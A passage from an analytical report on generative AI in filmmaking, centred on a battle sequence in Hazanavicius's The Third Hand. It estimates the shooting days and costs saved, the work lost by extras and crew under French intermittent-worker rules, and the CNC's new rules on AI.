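A year later Sarandos gave a more modest figure for a much longer piece of footage. He said the makers of *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary, produced its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). The two productions are too different for a strict comparison, but the drop from ten times as fast to twice as fast is more striking because the tools had improved in between. The most likely explanation is that *El Eternauta* was Netflix's best example. A single collapse may suit the software unusually well, while 17 minutes of footage will include some awkward shots. Maraval's figure may be a best case too, since it describes a single sequence that he chose to mention.

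Netflix also told shareholders in July 2026 that its partners had used generative AI in 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production. The uses included crowd scenes and historical battle scenes, so Hazanavicius's use of AI on a First World War battle seems fairly ordinary for the time he was shooting. According to Gerut, Sarandos added that without AI some productions would have had to scale back important shots because they lacked the money or time. Maraval makes a similar argument about films that directors couldn't otherwise afford. Sarandos's claim also means that some of the 300 titles can't be compared with a slower version made without AI, because those productions would have scaled back the shots instead.

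It is hard to judge from the company's account how the collapse looked to viewers. *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Sarandos said audiences were "thrilled" with it, but Sarandos offered no survey or viewing figures for the sequence. The series came out on 30 April, eleven weeks before the call, so many people probably watched the building fall without knowing that AI was used in making the sequence.

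### One filmmaker and 3,229 attempts

Kévin Mendiboure made his short film *Catacombs* alone with AI, without a shoot, in 242 hours. He had had the idea for ten years and considered it impossible to make. The software produced 3,229 outputs along the way, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). One image from the film shows two men and a robot in front of a ruined Paris, a view that a low-budget production could hardly film.

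The hours come to about six working weeks, or an average of four and a half minutes per generation, including any time Mendiboure spent writing instructions, waiting, choosing and editing. It isn't clear whether all 3,229 generations were video clips. Filmmakers often generate still pictures first and then animate the best ones. If Mendiboure did this, the number of clips would be much lower.

The number of attempts per finished shot would be more useful, but there is no published count of the film's shots. The table shows what that number would be for three hypothetical shot counts.

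| Shots in the finished film (invented) | Generations per shot | Working time per shot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 200 | 16 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 300 | 11 | 48 minutes |

Even the lowest figure in the table means discarding ten results for each one kept. In ByteDance's own tests of Seedance 2.0, only about half the clips followed the instructions satisfactorily. The higher discard rate is consistent with that result, because a director also has to consider continuity, acting and rhythm.

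At these rates, the twelve shots that needed later work in the invented two-day schedule above would take one person between 10 and 29 hours. Hazanavicius's artists could easily need ten times as long per shot, or more. Mendiboure was free to accept whatever looked good, but they have to match François Civil's face, the real mud and the camera moves from the two days of filming, and produce images good enough for a cinema screen. *Catacombs* suggests that generating the images is a small part of the work and that matching and repairing them would take up most of it.

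### Two attempts to change a face

The battle in *The Third Hand* includes a leading actor, so it matters how well AI handles a face the audience knows. Two films from 2026 used AI on familiar faces, with opposite results.

#### *Flesh Impact*

Maggie Gyllenhaal's 17-minute film imagines Marilyn Monroe alive at 100. Ellen Burstyn plays Monroe at that age, and Dakota Johnson plays her at 30. The car company Genesis Motor America commissioned the film and asked Gyllenhaal to use AI. Her team licensed some of Monroe's films, trained a model on them and put Monroe's face on Johnson's, according to The A.V. Club's *Maggie Gyllenhaal tinkered with AI on her new Marilyn Monroe short film*.

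Gyllenhaal discarded the result. At a panel during the Venice festival in September 2026, she said the method "fundamentally did not work" and that Johnson's own performance was "so much more moving, human, alive". CP24's *Director Maggie Gyllenhaal ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film* (2026) takes this as a sign of the current limits of AI video.

That may be reading too much into it. Gyllenhaal described no flickering or melting faces, and the model may have produced a convincing Monroe. She complained that the new face covered up the acting. A better model might copy Monroe's features more accurately and still lose what Johnson was doing with her own. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a leading actor's face, but it has little bearing on a distant line of soldiers.

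Gyllenhaal could change her mind about the AI because she had filmed Johnson's whole performance. She lost some weeks of effort by dropping it, but the film was intact. A director who films a battle in two days, relying on AI to supply the rest later, has no complete version to fall back on. If the generated soldiers look wrong in post-production, the director has to keep trying, pay for conventional effects, cut the shots, or bring everyone back to the field to reshoot.

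Gyllenhaal also repeated a forecast she had heard from others that a film costing $40 million would soon cost $4 million with AI, and perhaps eventually $40,000. Her team did not measure this. On her own film, the AI work added time and saved none.

#### *The Unknown*

Arthur Harari used AI in *The Unknown* for a scene in which Léa Seydoux appears to kiss herself. The film is a body-swap story in which a photographer wakes up in the body of a woman played by Seydoux. At the Marrakech festival on 22 November 2026, Harari said of the kiss, "we had to use a deepfake tool to do that", as Inquisitr's *Arthur Harari explains deepfake use in Léa Seydoux scene* (2026) reports. A deepfake tool learns one person's face from pictures and puts it on somebody else's.

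Filmmakers have made one actor appear as two people since the silent era, usually by filming the actor twice and joining the halves of the frame. A kiss is much harder to do that way because the faces touch and one covers part of the other. The usual solution would be to film a stand-in and add Seydoux's face later. Harari hasn't explained the set-up in detail, but a deepfake tool would suit that approach.

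Hazanavicius gave no figures for time or money, and he doesn't seem to have used AI to save either. The film premiered in competition at Cannes in May, and there are no complaints about the scene in the coverage of his remarks. One short, carefully controlled change to real footage seems to have caused no problems. The mixed method described earlier, in which artists extend real footage of a battle, also keeps a filmed performance at the centre of the shot, but it would need many more such changes.

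When an audience member asked Harari about AI, he said he had never used it and saw no place for it in his creative work. The deepfake came up moments later. He stressed that a person had programmed and controlled the tool, and that "there was always a human involved". He said he wasn't against AI in principle and considered it legitimate for simple research, but he called its use in screenwriting "a very slippery slope" and worried that once it gets "a foot in the door" people will use it at every opportunity.

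He may have taken the question to be about writing, in which case there is no contradiction. Or he may think of a deepfake as an ordinary visual effect. Either way, one person could say that a film used AI and another that it didn't. Maraval could likewise be using "AI" for some tools that Hazanavicius's effects team would just call software.

### What viewers saw in *Cliff Booth*

David Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* is the clearest case of an audience objecting to AI. In this Netflix film, written by Quentin Tarantino, Brad Pitt returns as the stuntman he played in *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Fincher is famous for his attention to detail and for effects that nobody notices, so he should have been among the directors most likely to use AI without drawing objections.

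#### The complaints

Complaints that David Fincher's new film used AI began around 19 November 2026, after early screenings. Patrick Tomasso, an independent filmmaker and critic, wrote that he had walked out "completely gutted" by some of the most blatant use of AI he had seen in a studio film. He listed faces that changed mid-scene, odd physics, garbled fine lines, "full body performance swaps", and AI signs, fire and traffic. Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, adds a trailer shot of two people riding a wagon backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them.

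According to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*, a Next Best Picture review called the generative AI in key moments "nothing but an eyesore", and the credits include a "generative consultant".

These observations are about how the pictures look, so attributing the faults to AI is a guess. A face that changes during a shot and lettering that dissolves into nonsense are stronger evidence, because they are typical of video models and rare in older effects. Fire that looks false and cars that move as if weightless are weaker evidence, because conventional effects can also produce them.

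*David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI* (Yee, 2026) quotes Tomasso, who wrote that he was "shocked it's not in everyone's reviews". So some professional critics either missed the faults or didn't think them worth mentioning. The first reviews were solid, and the argument about AI grew afterwards. People who look for AI will find more of it, and they will probably also blame it for some things it didn't do.

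#### What Fincher confirmed

Fincher has confirmed at least one use, unlike most of the items on Tomasso's list. When an actor looked best in one take but said the line best in another, he used AI to match the lips in the first take to the sound from the second. Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, a Russian article that cites Variety, reports that the actors needed only four or five days to re-record dialogue. About 5% of the film needed conventional dialogue replacement, and AI handled the rest of the matching.

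Fincher also admitted that a few shots weren't perfect yet, but he was confident the team could fix them. The film comes out in cinemas and then on streaming a month later, so the version most people watch may differ slightly from the one Tomasso saw.

The evidence for the other items varies in strength:

- **Confirmed by Fincher:** AI changed lip movements to fit the sound from other takes.
- **Reported before the release:** Bloomberg wrote in March that the director was using tools from InterPositive, an AI company that Ben Affleck founded and Netflix bought. The "generative consultant" credit points the same way, but doesn't say which shots were involved.
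- **Guessed by viewers:** AI made the signs, fire and traffic, replaced whole performances, and put the horses on the wrong side of the wagon.

Fincher may have confirmed more than this, since The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026) describes him detailing several digital alterations. The guesses aren't necessarily false just because he talked about something else. Changing lips could explain part of what viewers saw, since a model that redraws a mouth can easily alter the rest of the face.

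The confirmed use of AI is almost irrelevant to *The Third Hand*, because a silent film has no spoken lines to match. The suspected uses matter more, because a battle is mostly fire, moving crowds and bodies that have to obey gravity. If those shots in *Cliff Booth* really were AI, Netflix's money and Fincher's direction weren't enough to hide it. Hazanavicius would have to do better on a €14.2 million budget, though short shots and smoke would help him.

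#### Fincher's defence

Fincher argues that film is only about a hundred years old and that it would be strange to stop developing it now. He told the Los Angeles Times he was "not a Luddite", mentioned being able to change the colour of a person's eyes, and said of AI, "Well, it exists. Should we not use it?" The A.V. Club asked in response how far directors can go before the computer is doing the developing for them.

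More specifically, he argues that AI gives him control, letting him correct a shot that is slightly out of focus or remove a hair that falls across an actor's eye. "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of," he said. In *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire*, Landymore (2026) contrasts this remark with the faults that viewers had spotted at once.

Both could be right. A film might contain hundreds of corrections that nobody notices and a dozen that look terrible. Viewers can only complain about the dozen, so their reactions are a poor measure of how much AI a film contains or how well it usually works. But Fincher's defence covers only small repairs to good footage, such as fixing a hair across an eye. The angriest complaints were about large, obvious things like the traffic and the fire, and his defence doesn't justify those if AI did make them.

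#### Fewer takes

Fincher also expects AI to shorten filming, but in a different way from the one Maraval described. He is known for asking actors to repeat a scene dozens of times. In future he would like to film each scene 20 to 25 times instead of 50, and use AI to repair focus, steady the camera or make a close-up from existing footage. He would still use a full crew and real sets, lighting, costumes and make-up. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* also gives 25 takes, while Welch (2026), in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, quotes him saying that people "will only have to do it 15 times".

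These are hopes for later films, not results from *Cliff Booth*. The saving would also depend heavily on the director, since halving the number of takes would help Fincher much more than someone who normally films four. In a battle scene, where preparing and resetting can take most of an hour per take, even two fewer takes of each shot would help. Part of Maraval's eight days could have come from filming fewer takes, if Hazanavicius was willing to accept one with a visible cable or a soldier out of step and have artists repair it afterwards.

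### Filming time, total time and who did the counting

| Production | Filming time | Total time | Source of the figures | Did anyone notice the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Killing Satoshi* | 20 days, with no conventional schedule to compare | Unknown; 30 weeks of post-production | Its producers | Audiences hadn't seen it by September |
| *El Eternauta* | No claim | One sequence "10 times faster" in post-production | Netflix | Netflix revealed it eleven weeks after release |
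| *The American Experiment* | No claim | 17 minutes in half the time | Netflix | No reaction reported with the figures |
| *Catacombs* | No conventional shoot | 242 hours, with nothing to compare | Presumably Mendiboure | The AI was part of the publicity |
| *Flesh Impact* | No saving | Rose, by an unknown amount | Nobody published any | Gyllenhaal rejected it before release |
| *The Unknown* | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody published any | No complaints in the coverage of Harari's remarks |
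| *Cliff Booth* | Fewer takes hoped for on later films | Unknown | Fincher | Yes, though not every critic mentioned it |

None of these productions has published both a planned conventional schedule and the schedule it actually followed. Maraval's comparison rests on a single sentence, but it is therefore more specific about filming than anything from the better-documented productions. *Killing Satoshi* comes closest to supporting it, because its 20 days for a whole feature make two days for one sequence look quite believable.

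There is much less evidence on total time. Only Netflix says that the whole job got faster, and only for selected footage. On *Killing Satoshi*, up to 1,650 weeks of artists' work followed 20 days of filming, or about 80 weeks for each day. At that rate, two days of filming would require around 165 weeks of work, or ten artists for four months. This is probably far too high for *The Third Hand*, because Liman's artists had to replace every background in the film, while Hazanavicius seems to have had a real field or set for at least some of his shots. Even a tenth of that would be four months' work for one person.

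All the published savings figures come from people with a reason to make them sound large. Kavanaugh was promoting an AI company, and Sarandos was talking to investors. The figures may be accurate, but both men's estimates for the version without AI are as hard to check as Maraval's ten-day figure.

Whether audiences notice AI seems to depend on how much of the picture it has changed and on what they know beforehand. Viewers of *El Eternauta* had no particular reason to look for it, but by the time *Cliff Booth* opened, people had been reading about Fincher and AI for months. Viewers of *The Third Hand* will also have advance notice when it comes out in 2027, because Maraval has already said publicly which sequence to examine.

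## What eight fewer days save, and whose work they remove

Maraval gave the saving in days. To turn it into money, a producer would need three amounts that nobody has published for *The Third Hand*. The calculation itself is simple:

$$S = D \times c - A + V$$

- $S$ is the net saving.
- $D$ is the number of shooting days avoided, which is eight by Maraval's count.
- $c$ is what each of those days would have cost.
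- $A$ is the cost of the AI work, including the artists who choose, match and repair the generated images.
- $V$ is the cost of any conventional visual effects that the ten-day version would have needed and the AI version doesn't.

"Ten days to two" gives only $D$, which is half of the first term.

The amounts also depend on each other. If the ten-day battle had hundreds of extras and real explosions, each day would have been expensive but the film would have needed few added effects, so $c$ is high and $V$ is low. With fifty extras and a digital army, $c$ falls and $V$ rises. Assuming both a huge crowd and a huge effects bill would count the cost of the same soldiers twice.

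$c$ should include only the costs saved by cutting a day of filming. The script and a lead actor on a flat fee cost the same however long the battle takes to film. Digging a trench of a given length costs about as much for two days of filming as for ten.

French producers already make a similar comparison when they choose between a studio and a real location. According to FICAM (2026), the federation of France's technical film companies, the director and assistant director give their views, then the production compares estimates and decides with the producer. The number of shooting days is one factor, along with the price of building the set, location rent, crew safety and the production's habits. FICAM warns that professional bias can affect the result. A producer comparing AI with a conventionally filmed battle would have even less experience to draw on.

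### A worked example

There were 64 weekdays between 8 June and 4 September 2026, excluding the 14 July holiday. If the crew filmed on all of them and half of the €14.2 million budget went on the shoot, an average day would have cost about €111,000, and eight days about €0.9 million, or 6% of the budget.

Both assumptions are rough, and national figures can improve them a little. In the CNC's *La production cinématographique en 2023*, Carrot, Tyl, Guerrieri and colleagues (2024) put the average shoot for a French fiction film at 33 days. FICAM (2025) estimated 6.5 weeks for January to September 2024, or 32.5 days at five days a week. *The Third Hand* probably took longer to shoot, since it cost far more than an average French film. If it had been shot in 33 days, each day would have cost nearly twice as much as in the first example.

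The shoot's share of the budget is harder to find. CNC (2018) divided the cost of fiction films in 2017 into pay (57.8%), technical costs (10.5%) and shooting expenses (31.7%). Two years later, the share for pay was 58.2% in CNC's *Les coûts de production*, which uses final costs from after filming. Applied to a budget of €14.2 million, the 2017 split gives €8.2 million for pay, €1.5 million for technical costs and €4.5 million for shooting expenses.

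That last figure doesn't cover the whole cost of the shoot. An earlier study in the series, *Les coûts de production des films en 2012*, counts sets, costumes, transport, living expenses and insurance as shooting expenses, but puts the wages of the people on set under pay. Adding a third of the pay bill to the shooting expenses gives 51% of the budget, so half the budget is a reasonable guess for the shoot, though some of that money goes on preparation.

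The table shows what eight average days would be worth under different assumptions.

| Share of the budget spent on the shoot | 64 shooting days | 50 shooting days | 33 shooting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €0.7 million (5%) | €0.9 million (6%) | €1.4 million (10%) |
| 50% | €0.9 million (6%) | €1.1 million (8%) | €1.7 million (12%) |
| 60% | €1.1 million (8%) | €1.4 million (10%) | €2.1 million (15%) |

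A battle day almost certainly costs more than an average one. If each extra costs €250 a day, an invented figure for pay, employer's contributions, uniform, food and transport, a crowd of 150 would add €37,500 to the cost of an average day. A crowd of 400 would add €100,000, nearly doubling the cost even without explosives. If a battle day costs twice as much as an average one, every amount in the table doubles, and the first example rises to €1.8 million, or 12.5% of the budget.

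The saving could be larger, because the two remaining days may also cost less than conventional battle days. If two days at the average daily cost replaced ten at double the average, the saving would be €2 million.

The cost of the AI work has to be subtracted from the €0.9 million saving. The previous section's comparison with *Killing Satoshi* gave an estimate of about 165 weeks of artists' work for two days of filming, which was probably far too high for this film. That much work would cost about €410,000 at an invented rate of €2,500 per artist per week, including overheads, and would reduce the saving to less than €0.5 million, or about 3% of the budget. A tenth as much work would cost €41,000 and barely reduce the €0.9 million saving. The AI version would need about 355 weeks of extra work, or nearly fourteen people for six months, to cancel the saving.

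Conventional effects that the production no longer needed would raise the saving again. If the ten-day version had included €200,000 of digital soldiers, the saving in the pessimistic case would be nearly €0.7 million. France refunds part of many films' spending through tax credits, so a producer who spends less may get a smaller refund.

If Maraval's ten days were a real plan, a net saving of €0.5 million to €1.5 million seems plausible. That is useful on a film of this size, but a much smaller proportion of the budget than "ten to two" might suggest.

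### Who gains from a cheaper battle

The budget probably already reflected the planned use of AI. If so, the producers either never had to raise the money it saved or spent that money on another part of the film.

If the money saved was never raised, the film's backers gain most, because a small saving can make a large difference to profit. For example, if the conventional version would have cost €15.1 million and the backers eventually get back €16 million, they would make €0.9 million on the conventional version and €1.8 million on the AI version, so a 6% cut in cost would double their profit. AV Club takes Maraval's phrase "more profitable" to be about investors, and Maraval probably meant this effect. Les Compagnons du Cinéma, Studiocanal and any other backers would share the gain according to their contracts. Studiocanal may benefit both as a producer and as the French distributor.

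A cheaper shoot doesn't raise a sales agent's commission. On €3 million of sales, an agent taking 20% earns €600,000 no matter how much the battle cost to film. Goodfellas would gain from the lower cost only if it had invested in the film.

The film benefits if the director can spend the savings on it. Hazanavicius could have paid for a better third hand, or for eight more days of shooting in the mad scientist's laboratory. With the extra days, the shoot would be as long as it would have been without AI, and the main crew would lose no work. The extras, armourers and stunt performers would still lose theirs, because the laboratory scenes don't require them.

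### Counting the work

A shooting day can employ sixty people or six hundred, so the amount of work lost by cutting eight days could vary widely. The following count is invented, like the two-day schedule earlier, and assumes a conventional battle with an average of 150 extras a day. One unit is one person working for one day.

| Group | Ten-day version | Two-day version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
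| Extras | 1,500 | 80 | −1,420 |
| Main crew of 80 | 800 | 160 | −640 |
| Additional dressers, make-up artists and assistants for the crowd | 200 | 10 | −190 |
| Stunt performers, armourers and explosives technicians | 150 | 20 | −130 |
| Set builders, before the shoot | 600 | 200 | −400 |
| Effects and AI artists | 100 | 400 | +300 |
| **Total** | **3,350** | **870** | **−2,480** |

Extras account for about half of the work removed. Most of them lose ten days of work rather than eight, because the two-day version needs only forty extras a day and at least 110 of the 150 are not hired at all.

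France's general minimum wage was about €12 an hour before deductions in early 2026, or €96 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the extras in the example together lose about €136,000 in pay, and one who would have worked all ten days loses €960. The film industry's collective agreement sets its own minimum for each occupation, and skilled crew earn well above the general minimum, so €96 is the lowest figure for a lost day.

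The main crew's loss is the least certain. Producers usually hire camera operators, electricians and sound recordists by the week for the whole shoot. These people each lost a week and three days of work if removing the battle days shortened the shoot, but nothing if Hazanavicius used the time for other scenes.

Set builders may lose a lot of work that Maraval's figure doesn't include, because a shorter trench reduces their hours but not the number of shooting days. The same is true of the people who find, alter and dirty several hundred uniforms.

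The work added in post-production replaces only about a ninth of the lost days in this example. With 165 weeks of AI work, it would replace about a quarter. The new jobs would probably pay better per day than work as an extra, and they last longer, but few of the people who lost days could do them, because someone like an armourer can't retrain as a compositor between June and September.

The new work may not be in France either. Carrot and colleagues found that 35 of the 200 French films with digital effects that the CNC approved in 2023 had the work done abroad, most often in Belgium. That was 17.5%, up from 12.6% a year earlier. But the lost work might have been abroad too. In 2023, 71 of 191 French fiction films shot partly or entirely outside France, for an average of 19 days each. A Verdun scene filmed conventionally, with hundreds of soldiers, would have been a good candidate for a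 country with cheaper extras. In that case, AI could have removed work abroad and kept two days of work in France.

### What 64 hours can cost

Eight fewer days, at eight hours each, means 64 fewer hours of work. For many French film workers, the effect on their unemployment benefit can matter more than the lost wages.

France has special unemployment rules for *intermittents du spectacle*, the artists and technicians who work on short contracts in film, television and live performance. To qualify, they must work 507 hours in 12 months. They then receive benefits for up to 12 months for the days they don't work, after which the administration checks their hours again.

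That threshold still applies. The rules continued unchanged from January 2025, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Mme Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, salue l’entrée en vigueur*. Medef, the main employers' federation, tried to raise the threshold to 557 hours in early 2026. Talks ended on 25 February, and in *Assurance chômage* (2026) the CGT celebrated the outcome as a victory for performing-arts workers. In July, Unédic, which manages the unemployment insurance scheme, still gave the threshold as 507 hours in *Allocataires après un CDD d’intermittent du spectacle* (2026).

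Sixty-four hours is about an eighth of the 507-hour requirement. Someone with 700 hours in the year can lose that many and still qualify, but someone with 540 drops to 476 and has to find four more days of work before the check. Anyone who would have had between 507 and 570 hours is at risk in the same way.

A worker who misses the 507-hour threshold can lose far more in benefit than in pay. Unédic found that performing-arts workers on benefit received an average of €1,150 net a month in 2024. Over a full year that is €13,800, about 18 times the minimum pay for the eight days. The loss would often be smaller, because a worker can qualify later in the year or turn to other support. Answering a parliamentary question from Favennec-Bécot (2026), the government acknowledged that reaching 507 hours can be difficult and pointed to the wider system of income support.

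Crew members who worked on the whole of *The Third Hand* are probably fairly safe. Sixty-four eight-hour days come to 512 hours, so a technician who worked all of them could have passed the 507-hour threshold on this film alone. Extras, and dressers who come in only for crowd scenes, are much more exposed because they have to add up days from many productions. The union SUD Culture's *Intermittence pour toustes* (2026) puts the average for *intermittents* at only 419 hours a year. If that is right, the average worker is 88 hours short before losing any days to AI.

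France Travail, the national employment agency, advises newcomers to register only once they have all 507 hours. Those who register earlier may qualify under the general scheme instead, and then can't use their past hours to enter the performing-arts scheme. A young technician left short of 507 by the loss of 64 hours may have to choose between waiting without benefit and starting the count again.

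For people who already qualify, the unemployment scheme replaces some of the lost wages. The average benefit is €57 net per day covered, which would come to €456 if it covered all eight lost days. It may cover fewer, because Unédic reduces the number of payable days in a month using a formula based on hours worked. Workers and employers across the economy fund the scheme, so some of what a production saves on wages becomes a cost to them.

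The dispute over Medef's proposal gives some idea of how many people are near the threshold. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, La France insoumise, a left-wing party that opposed the proposal, said that raising the threshold by 50 hours would exclude about 10,000 people and delay 23,000. One battle sequence affects perhaps a few hundred people, and most of them would lose fewer than 64 hours or have far more hours than they need. But if many productions cut their crowd scenes in this way, the effect on extras could resemble that of a higher threshold.

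### What the employment figures can show

No French study seems to have measured yet how many film jobs AI has removed or created. General employment figures can't show AI's effect, because several larger changes are happening at once.

The number of *intermittents* fell by 2.3% in 2024, according to France Travail (2025), but it was still 24.7% higher than in 2010. These figures cover concerts and theatre as well as film. Among those receiving benefit at the end of 2024, 54% had worked mainly in live performance and 33% in recorded productions, so a sharp fall in work for film extras could easily go unnoticed in the total.

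Film shoots were also getting shorter long before video models were useful. FICAM found that the average shoot had shortened by more than 2.5 weeks, or over twelve working days, since 2008–2009. That is more than Maraval says AI removed from the battle. The CNC's figures show a much smaller drop, from 36 days in 2015 to 33 in 2023. If the two series are comparable, most of the drop came before 2014. Tighter budgets are a likely cause, since the CNC found that the average cost of a French fiction film fell by 12.6% between 2008 and 2017.

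Work also moves between countries. In the first nine months of 2024, French films shot for 11% fewer weeks in France and 18% more abroad than a year earlier. Foreign productions that use France's tax credit for international films cut their shooting there from more than 2,000 days a year in 2022 and 2023 to 1,000 in 2025. A committee report from the Assemblée nationale attributes the decline mainly to lower spending by streaming services and studios, and to better tax credits in competing countries. Losing 1,000 of those shooting days equals cutting eight days from each of 125 films.

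The eight days saved on *The Third Hand* equal about 0.1% of the 6,377 days that French fiction films shot in 2023. If all 191 of those films had each shot for eight fewer days, the total would have fallen by 24%. Few films contain a battle, though. If one film in ten saved eight days, the total would fall by about 2.4%, which is roughly the size of drop that ordinary year-to-year variation could hide.

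A better study would follow occupations instead of the whole workforce. France Travail already draws on employers' declarations of short contracts. Researchers could compare the days worked by extras, set builders and effects artists on similar films with and without AI. They would have to include post-production and find a way to count artists who work abroad or as freelancers.

No French union seems to have commented publicly on this battle. The unions' campaigns in 2026 have focused on benefits and public funding. On 1 December, Chazaud (2026) described the position of Force Ouvrière's arts federation in *Culture, audiovisuel et médias*. She warned of an unprecedented risk to jobs, which she linked to cuts planned in the 2027 state budget and to falling local spending on culture.

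Those campaigns could affect how much work someone can lose to AI and still qualify for benefit. SUD Culture wants to lower the threshold to 419 hours, which would let someone with exactly 507 hours lose 64 and still qualify with 443. Under Medef's 557 hours, the same person wouldn't have qualified even before the loss. SUD Culture also objects to subcontracting that pushes people into self-employment without a stable wage. An effects artist on a fixed-term contract can build up hours towards benefit, but a freelancer who sends invoices doesn't. Whether a production employs its AI artists or pays them as freelancers could therefore matter as much to them as the number of jobs.

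### Could the film have afforded ten days?

When asked about the lost jobs, Maraval said in part that AI lets directors tell stories they couldn't otherwise afford. If that is true of *The Third Hand*, fewer people lost work than you would expect from the eight days saved.

The number of days of work lost is the number the production would have filmed without AI, minus the two it filmed with AI. The loss is eight days if it would have filmed all ten, but only two if it would have settled for a smaller attack filmed in four. If Hazanavicius would have opened instead with a single shell landing near the hero, filmed in one day, AI added a day of work. If the whole film depended on the battle, AI may have helped create every job on it.

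The money saved depends on the same comparison. Measured against a four-day battle at average cost, AI saved only about €220,000 in filming. If the AI work cost €410,000, the higher estimate, the production spent more than the four-day battle would have cost. It got a bigger battle, which may have been a good artistic decision.

Hazanavicius's career offers some evidence of how much he could have raised for *The Third Hand*. *The Search*, his war film set in Chechnya, had a budget of €20 million, nearly €6 million more than *The Third Hand* cost. But he raised that money more than a decade earlier, in unusually good circumstances. He told AFC, the French cinematographers' association, that the film was "a pretty hard sell to the powers-that-be", and that the success of *The Artist* had given him a more or less free hand.

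Film funding had tightened since then. France approved 290 feature films in 2025, 19 fewer than the year before, and total investment was €1.37 billion, according to Cineuropa's *Francia produjo 290 largometrajes en 2025*. The broadcaster Canal+, a major source of film funding, had sharply reduced its commitments. But the fall was smaller than many had feared, and *The Third Hand* still raised about three times the average of €4.7 million per film.

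A production that can raise €14.2 million might well find another €0.9 million, or cut that much from other scenes, but €2 million would be much harder. So the affordability argument is weak if the ten-day battle was modest, and fairly strong if it involved hundreds of extras every day.

AV Club suggests that ingenuity could have replaced the money, pointing out that David Cronenberg's *Videodrome* showed a hand plunging into a man's abdomen on a tiny budget and without AI. That is a fair point about the third hand, since a good prosthetics artist can make one convincing stomach. But Maraval was talking about the battle, and a large attack needs either a lot of people or a way of faking them.

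The most likely alternative is a smaller conventional battle, probably with some older digital effects. If so, the real loss is between zero and eight days, and both the saving and the harm are smaller than the headline figure.

That reasoning applies to one film, and it gets weaker as the method spreads. Once financiers know that a crew can film a battle in two days, they may refuse to pay for ten, even on a production that could have afforded them. Crews on those later films would lose work they would otherwise have had, whether or not Hazanavicius could have paid for a longer shoot.

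## Rules on funding, labelling, festivals and awards

*The Third Hand* won public funding in March 2026, began filming in June and should reach cinemas in 2027. French and European authorities brought in several rules on AI during that period, so whether a rule applies to the film depends on when it took effect as well as what it covers. Nobody seems to have accused the production of breaking any of them.

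### The advance on receipts

The Cour des comptes (2023), France's public audit office, pointed out that most CNC aid is automatic. A producer earns it through the commercial results of earlier films and spends it on new ones. The advance on receipts goes instead to projects that a committee recommends. Readers assess the script, the committee discusses the strongest projects, and the CNC's president decides. The producer repays the advance without interest from the film's income. If the film earns too little, the CNC loses some or all of the money.

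Cineuropa lists *The Third Hand* as one of three projects that won an advance in a session for directors making at least their fourth feature. The size of the advance isn't public.

When the committee met, applicants probably had no general duty to describe their use of AI. A 2026 report by the Assemblée nationale describes a planned framework under which applicants would tell the juries how they had used it. The culture ministry hoped to finish the framework by that summer. At least one CNC fund, which supports works made for social media platforms, already paid particular attention to AI tools that could affect how a work is created or made, according to Les-aides.fr.

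The rules then became stricter. During the Cannes festival in May 2026, the culture minister, Catherine Pégard, announced that the CNC would revise its rules to bar entirely synthetic content from aid. The CNC adopted new rules on AI on 14 October. They appeared in the official journal on 31 October, according to Satellifacts' *CNC : le RGA intègre les règles d'octroi des aides* (2026), and took effect the next day.

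Judging by published accounts, these changes would barely affect *The Third Hand*. The CNC no longer supports dubbing or subtitling done by AI without human authors or actors (Zast, 2026, *CNC : aides au doublage et sous-titrage réservées aux humains*). The film is silent, so it has no voices to dub and probably only a few title cards to translate. Excluding entirely synthetic works wouldn't affect it either, because the crew spent about twelve weeks filming actors.

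The CNC also banned AI from the assessment of applications, after at first letting its readers use it. According to *Interdiction de l'IA dans l'analyse des demandes d'aides du CNC* (Neyton, 2026), the French screenwriters' guild and four other groups had objected. They feared that readers would put unpublished scripts into systems with no proven safeguards, and that the software would favour familiar kinds of story. The ban applies to the CNC and its readers, so it doesn't limit how a director films a battle.

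The CNC adopted the rules seven months after awarding the advance, and the shoot was over by the time they were adopted. French authorities can't normally add conditions to aid they have already granted. The new rules are more likely to matter if the producers apply for further support, for example for visual effects or distribution. The producers must account to the CNC for what they spent. If they gave false information about the AI work, the CNC could demand its money back or exclude them from aid for a time.

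Early in 2026 the SACD, which represents writers and directors, asked the CNC to consider linking aid to human employment. That condition would be much harder for a film like this to meet, because one generated army doesn't make it entirely synthetic but might mean it hired too few people. In November the SACD called the new rules a step in the right direction and asked for more, according to Satellifacts' *Encadrement de l’IA par le CNC* (2026). The Assemblée nationale report also recommends varying the amount of aid according to how well applicants follow official good practice on AI. Hazanavicius's next film could therefore face conditions that this one didn't.

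### The director's contract

Maraval called the use of AI "the director's choice". Under French law a director is one of the authors of a film, and the SACD has negotiated recommended contract clauses on generative AI with producers' organisations. Under these clauses, as summarised in the Assemblée nationale report, a producer can't force an author to use generative AI or to work from generated material. An author who wants to use it needs the producer's express permission. The author also accepts that the producer may use it in production, for instance to prepare foreign versions or publicity images.

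If Hazanavicius's contract contains these clauses, he needed Les Compagnons du Cinéma's agreement before using the tools, and the company couldn't have made him use them to save money. But the clauses are only recommendations, and his contract is private. A breach would be a dispute between him and the producer, with no public penalty.

### Copying an extra and inventing a soldier

François Civil has more legal control over his image in the film than the extras do. French intellectual property law requires a performer's written permission to record and reproduce a performance, but this protection excludes extras, whom the law calls *artistes de complément*. Extras have to rely on their hiring contracts and on the general right to control one's own image, which French courts base on the right to privacy in the civil code. Data-protection law also applies if the production stores scans or photographs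 of identifiable people.

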